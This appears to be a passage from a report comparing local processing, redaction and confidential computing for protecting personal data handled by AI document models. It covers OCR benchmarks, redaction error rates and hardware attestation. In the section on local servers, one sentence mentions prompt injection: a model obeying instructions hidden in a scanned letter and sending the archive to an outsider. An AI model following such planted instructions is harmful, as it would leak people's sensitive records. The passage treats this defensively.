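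An organisation can also train a small model on its own forms. Patel and colleagues did this with synthetic insurance applications. Two trained Qwen models got 92.7 per cent of the fields right, compared with 76.8 per cent for GPT-4.1, a commercial model without this training. Most of the difference came from nine tick-box fields. On ordinary text fields, the trained models and GPT-4.1 were about equal.

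### Hardware and cost

These models fit on one graphics processor. *METATR* (2026) measured 7 to 9 gigabytes of graphics memory for models with two to three billion parameters, and about 20 for those with seven to eight billion. Speed is a bigger problem. In the test by Alsubhi and colleagues, Google took 1.7 seconds per page, olmOCR 2 took 12.2 and Surya 19.4. olmOCR 2 would therefore need 85 hours to read 25,000 one-page letters, so an office that receives that many each day would need four such processors to keep up.

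Processing pages in groups saves time, and *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) found that it also cut energy use per page by 38 to 85 per cent without reducing accuracy. For contracts that were nearly plain text, a simple text reader with a small language model was cheaper and more accurate than any model that processed the page image, but image models were better on forms with complex layouts. Even smaller tools need no graphics processor. *OCRia-nano-1* (2026) presents one with 8.1 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of OvisOCR2.

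Patel and colleagues estimated the cost for an imaginary company with 100,000 documents a month. A self-hosted model cost $23,800 in the first year, including $15,000 for development, against $11,600 for a cloud service. The self-hosted model became cheaper above about 440,000 documents a month, or 770,000 if maintenance cost another $1,000 a month. The self-hosting estimate is based on a graphics server rented from Amazon, so a company that wants to keep the pages in its own building would need to calculate the cost of buying and running one.

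### Whether a local server is safer

With local processing, the document provider never receives the pages, so it cannot keep, reuse or leak them, or be ordered to disclose them. The organisation does not have to track changes in the provider's terms or check where a sub-processor stores its logs. It can also disconnect the server from the internet, as DWP did with its letter-scanning platform. Disconnecting it limits the damage from prompt injection, because a model that follows instructions hidden in a letter cannot send the archive to an outsider.

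But an organization that runs a model locally has to install security updates, watch for intruders and check permissions itself. Large cloud companies have specialists for this work, while a small council may have one technician. Patel and colleagues write that systems under heavy review typically need three to ten times more engineering than their estimate, for security, monitoring and retraining. Even Capita, which had a security team, took 58 hours to isolate one infected computer. Downloaded software can also be a risk. The installer for OCRia-nano-1 checks a digital fingerprint of each model file, which would reveal whether someone had altered the file but not whether the original was flawed.

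An organisation that keeps the original files on its own network needs competent security even if it sends pages to a well-protected cloud, because the cloud does not protect those originals. This weakens the maintenance argument against local processing. A local document server adds little risk if it deletes its working copies and accepts no outside connections, but a lot if it accumulates transcripts and nobody updates it. An organisation that cannot name the person who will maintain the server is probably safer with a cloud service that processes pages in memory and deletes them immediately.

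### How software finds identifying details

Redaction tools combine several kinds of detector. Suppose a letter says, "Dr Rose Field rang me on 07700 900123." A pattern rule finds the telephone number because it has a fixed form. Names have no fixed form, so a trained model finds them by labelling each word as the beginning of a name, the continuation of one or neither. The surrounding words help it decide whether Rose Field is a person or a place. The software then replaces each detail with a placeholder, such as PERSON_1, and uses the same placeholder wherever that person appears.

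*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs for redacting text before it reaches a language model: pattern matching alone, the redaction tool Presidio, and two combinations of pattern matching with a name detector. It measures how many personal details each design catches and how many useful business terms it leaves in place. It tests them on synthetic text, which is easier to redact than real letters.

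To redact a scan, the organisation must first run OCR locally. If it wants to send the page image, it also has to black out the right area, because a misplaced box can leave half a name visible. Alsubhi and colleagues judged the boxes that Surya drew around lines of text to be good on 46 of 48 pages, but Tesseract's on only 24. Sending only the redacted text avoids the need for accurate boxes and also hides logos and signatures, but the model then doesn't receive the layout.

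### What recent tests found

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested 35 systems on 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones. They divided the details into those that a tool must always remove and those whose sensitivity depends on the context. Their measure, the R-Score, is not the same as recall:

> R-Score = required details covered ÷ (all required details + penalties for mistakes)

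If a letter contains ten details that must be redacted and a tool removes nine of them, the tool's recall is 90 per cent. If it also blacks out two harmless phrases, its R-Score falls to 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

The best general language models, with access to software tools, averaged 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a smaller model made for this job, scored 0.58. On the 48 documents that 85 volunteers also redacted, the best models scored 0.81, against 0.77 for the volunteers. The volunteers agreed with 89.4 per cent of the required redactions, the closest reported figure to recall, so manual redaction would not guarantee that all the required redactions are made either.

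*REDACT* (2026) tested detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 score of 0.636. Rule-based detection did worst on highly sensitive details and on details that the text did not state word for word. Both kinds are common in letters about illness or family trouble.

### Two per cent of 125,000 identifiers

Even a much better tool would miss many details at the scale of a public body. Take DWP's 25,000 letters a day, and suppose that each contains five identifiers and that the software finds 98 per cent of them:

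> 25,000 × 5 = 125,000 identifiers
>
> 125,000 × 0.02 = 2,500 missed
>
> 25,000 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 2,400 letters with at least one miss

The last line assumes that misses are independent. In practice they cluster, because bad handwriting can make the software miss every name in a letter. Fewer letters would then be affected, but each would reveal more. At 90 per cent recall, the software would miss 12,500 identifiers a day, in about 10,200 letters.

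The office can improve on this by searching each letter for the name, address and reference number on the writer's record, allowing for one or two misread characters. This would miss a landlord or relative whom the office has no record of.

### What redaction leaves and what it costs

Someone may still be identifiable after every name and ID number is removed. In a town of 40,000 people, about 500 share a birth year, and about 250 of them are women. If one in 250 is on kidney dialysis, a letter that mentions the town, the writer's age and sex, and the dialysis may describe a single person. A neighbour could recognise her without any database. Redaction, unlike differential privacy for a trained model, sets no mathematical limit on what a reader can work out.

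*RedacBench* (2026) tests whether a reader can still infer sensitive facts from 514 redacted texts, rather than counting missed names. A tool could prevent such inferences by removing more context, but it is unclear how much is enough. In the study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, the volunteers agreed with only 47.7 per cent of the suggested redactions for details that depend on context.

Redaction also makes documents less useful. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool for fields such as public administration and health care, compares masking methods by how useful the masked text remains for later tasks. Replacing "Leeds" with "CITY" preserves more information than replacing it with random characters. If each person has the same label throughout, a model can also work out, for example, that the person who owes rent is the one in hospital. The organisation can keep the list matching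 labels to names on its own computer and use it to restore the names in the model's answer.

Labelling schemes don't help when the organisation needs the identifier itself. BMO's mortgage system has to compare the applicant's social insurance number across two documents, and a bank that opens an account needs the name and number from the passport. Redaction suits tasks such as sorting letters, summarising claims or drafting replies, but identity checks require the unredacted page, so the bank needs a local model or protected hardware for them.

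### How protected hardware works

A cloud company usually divides one physical machine among several customers. The program that does this, called a hypervisor, can read everything in each customer's memory, and so can an administrator who controls it. Confidential computing shuts the hypervisor out of a protected part of the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chipmaker AMD's version. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead work for Confidential.ai, which develops tools for such systems.

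Suppose an insurer wants a document model to read a medical report on a protected cloud machine:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine, which is a software computer reserved for the insurer. A security processor inside the chip creates an encryption key that the hypervisor never receives.
2. While the virtual machine loads, the security processor computes a fingerprint of its starting software. Changing a single byte would change the fingerprint.
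3. The insurer sends a random number and asks for proof of what is running. The security processor signs a report with a key derived from secrets built into the chip. The report contains the fingerprint and a code that ties it to the random number and to the virtual machine's secure connection.
4. The insurer checks the signature against AMD's certificates, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and confirms that debugging is off. This step is called remote attestation.
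5. If everything matches, the insurer sends the medical report through that connection. The chip decrypts data only inside itself and encrypts whatever it writes to the main memory. It also detects attempts by the hypervisor to alter or swap the contents.

The model can therefore read a page that the provider's administrators cannot, which a customer-held key for stored files does not achieve.

### What the insurer still has to trust

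The insurer has to trust AMD's chips, software and key management, as well as the document program itself. Attestation identifies the program but does not show what it does, so a program that copies every page into a log would pass the check. The insurer needs to inspect the source code and be able to reproduce the program's fingerprint from it. If the provider keeps the code secret, the insurer can confirm only that the program has not changed.

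The fingerprint also covers only the software present at the start, so it does not cover a model loaded from disk later unless the starting software checks that model. Pages and results that leave the protected memory need their own encryption. A graphics processor is outside the protected area by default, so a large model that depends on one needs further protection for that device. A small document model that runs on the main processor does not need this further protection.

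Finally, the insurer has to trust the company that houses the server. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke some of these protections by placing a device between the memory modules and the rest of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the weakness to encryption that always produces the same output for the same data at the same memory address, and explains that a full fix requires changes to the processor. Such attacks are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre.

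AMD's protections were not designed to stop physical attacks. The company has nevertheless added a startup check for one kind of memory manipulation, and the attestation report shows whether the check was completed. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the security guarantee should exclude physical access. That position is consistent, but the exclusion limits what the insurer gains, because the company that guards the building usually also employs the administrators the insurer wants to shut out.

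Asad and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't need physical access. Researchers used software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD chips, which let them forge attestation reports. A patch has closed the first flaw the researchers used. An insurer should therefore refuse to send pages to machines with old chips or outdated internal software, both of which it can identify from the attestation report.

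### The three methods against five threats

| Threat | Local processing | Redaction before upload | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured server or storage | Leaves the organisation responsible; a machine without an internet connection is much safer | Limits what strangers could read in the cloud copy; the originals are unaffected | Does not protect files stored with the wrong permissions |
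| Reuse by the provider | Removes it if cloud models are blocked | The provider can reuse only the redacted text, including missed details | Prevents it if the customer has checked that the program keeps no readable copies |
| Insider access | Removes the provider's staff, not the organisation's own | Hides most identifiers from the provider's staff; the organisation's staff still see the originals | Shuts out the provider's administrators, but not someone who can tamper with the hardware |
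| Foreign disclosure order | An order to a document provider finds no pages | The provider can hand over only redacted text | The provider can hand over only encrypted data, unless readable copies exist elsewhere |
| Staff error | Gives staff a safe tool, but they can still use a public chatbot | Helps only if every upload passes through the redaction software | Does not stop staff from sending a file elsewhere |

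Local processing protects best against access by the provider and orders from foreign authorities, so it suits identity papers and youth-care files if the organisation can maintain a server. Redaction is the easiest of the three to add to an existing cloud service, but it is too unreliable to be the only protection for sensitive letters. Confidential computing is most useful to an organisation that needs a cloud machine and can check the software on it.

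An organisation can also combine the methods. A benefits office could read and sort all its letters locally, then send only redacted extracts from the difficult ones to a model on protected hardware. The provider's administrators could not read any name the redaction software missed, and anyone who broke the hardware protection would find extracts with most of the names removed.
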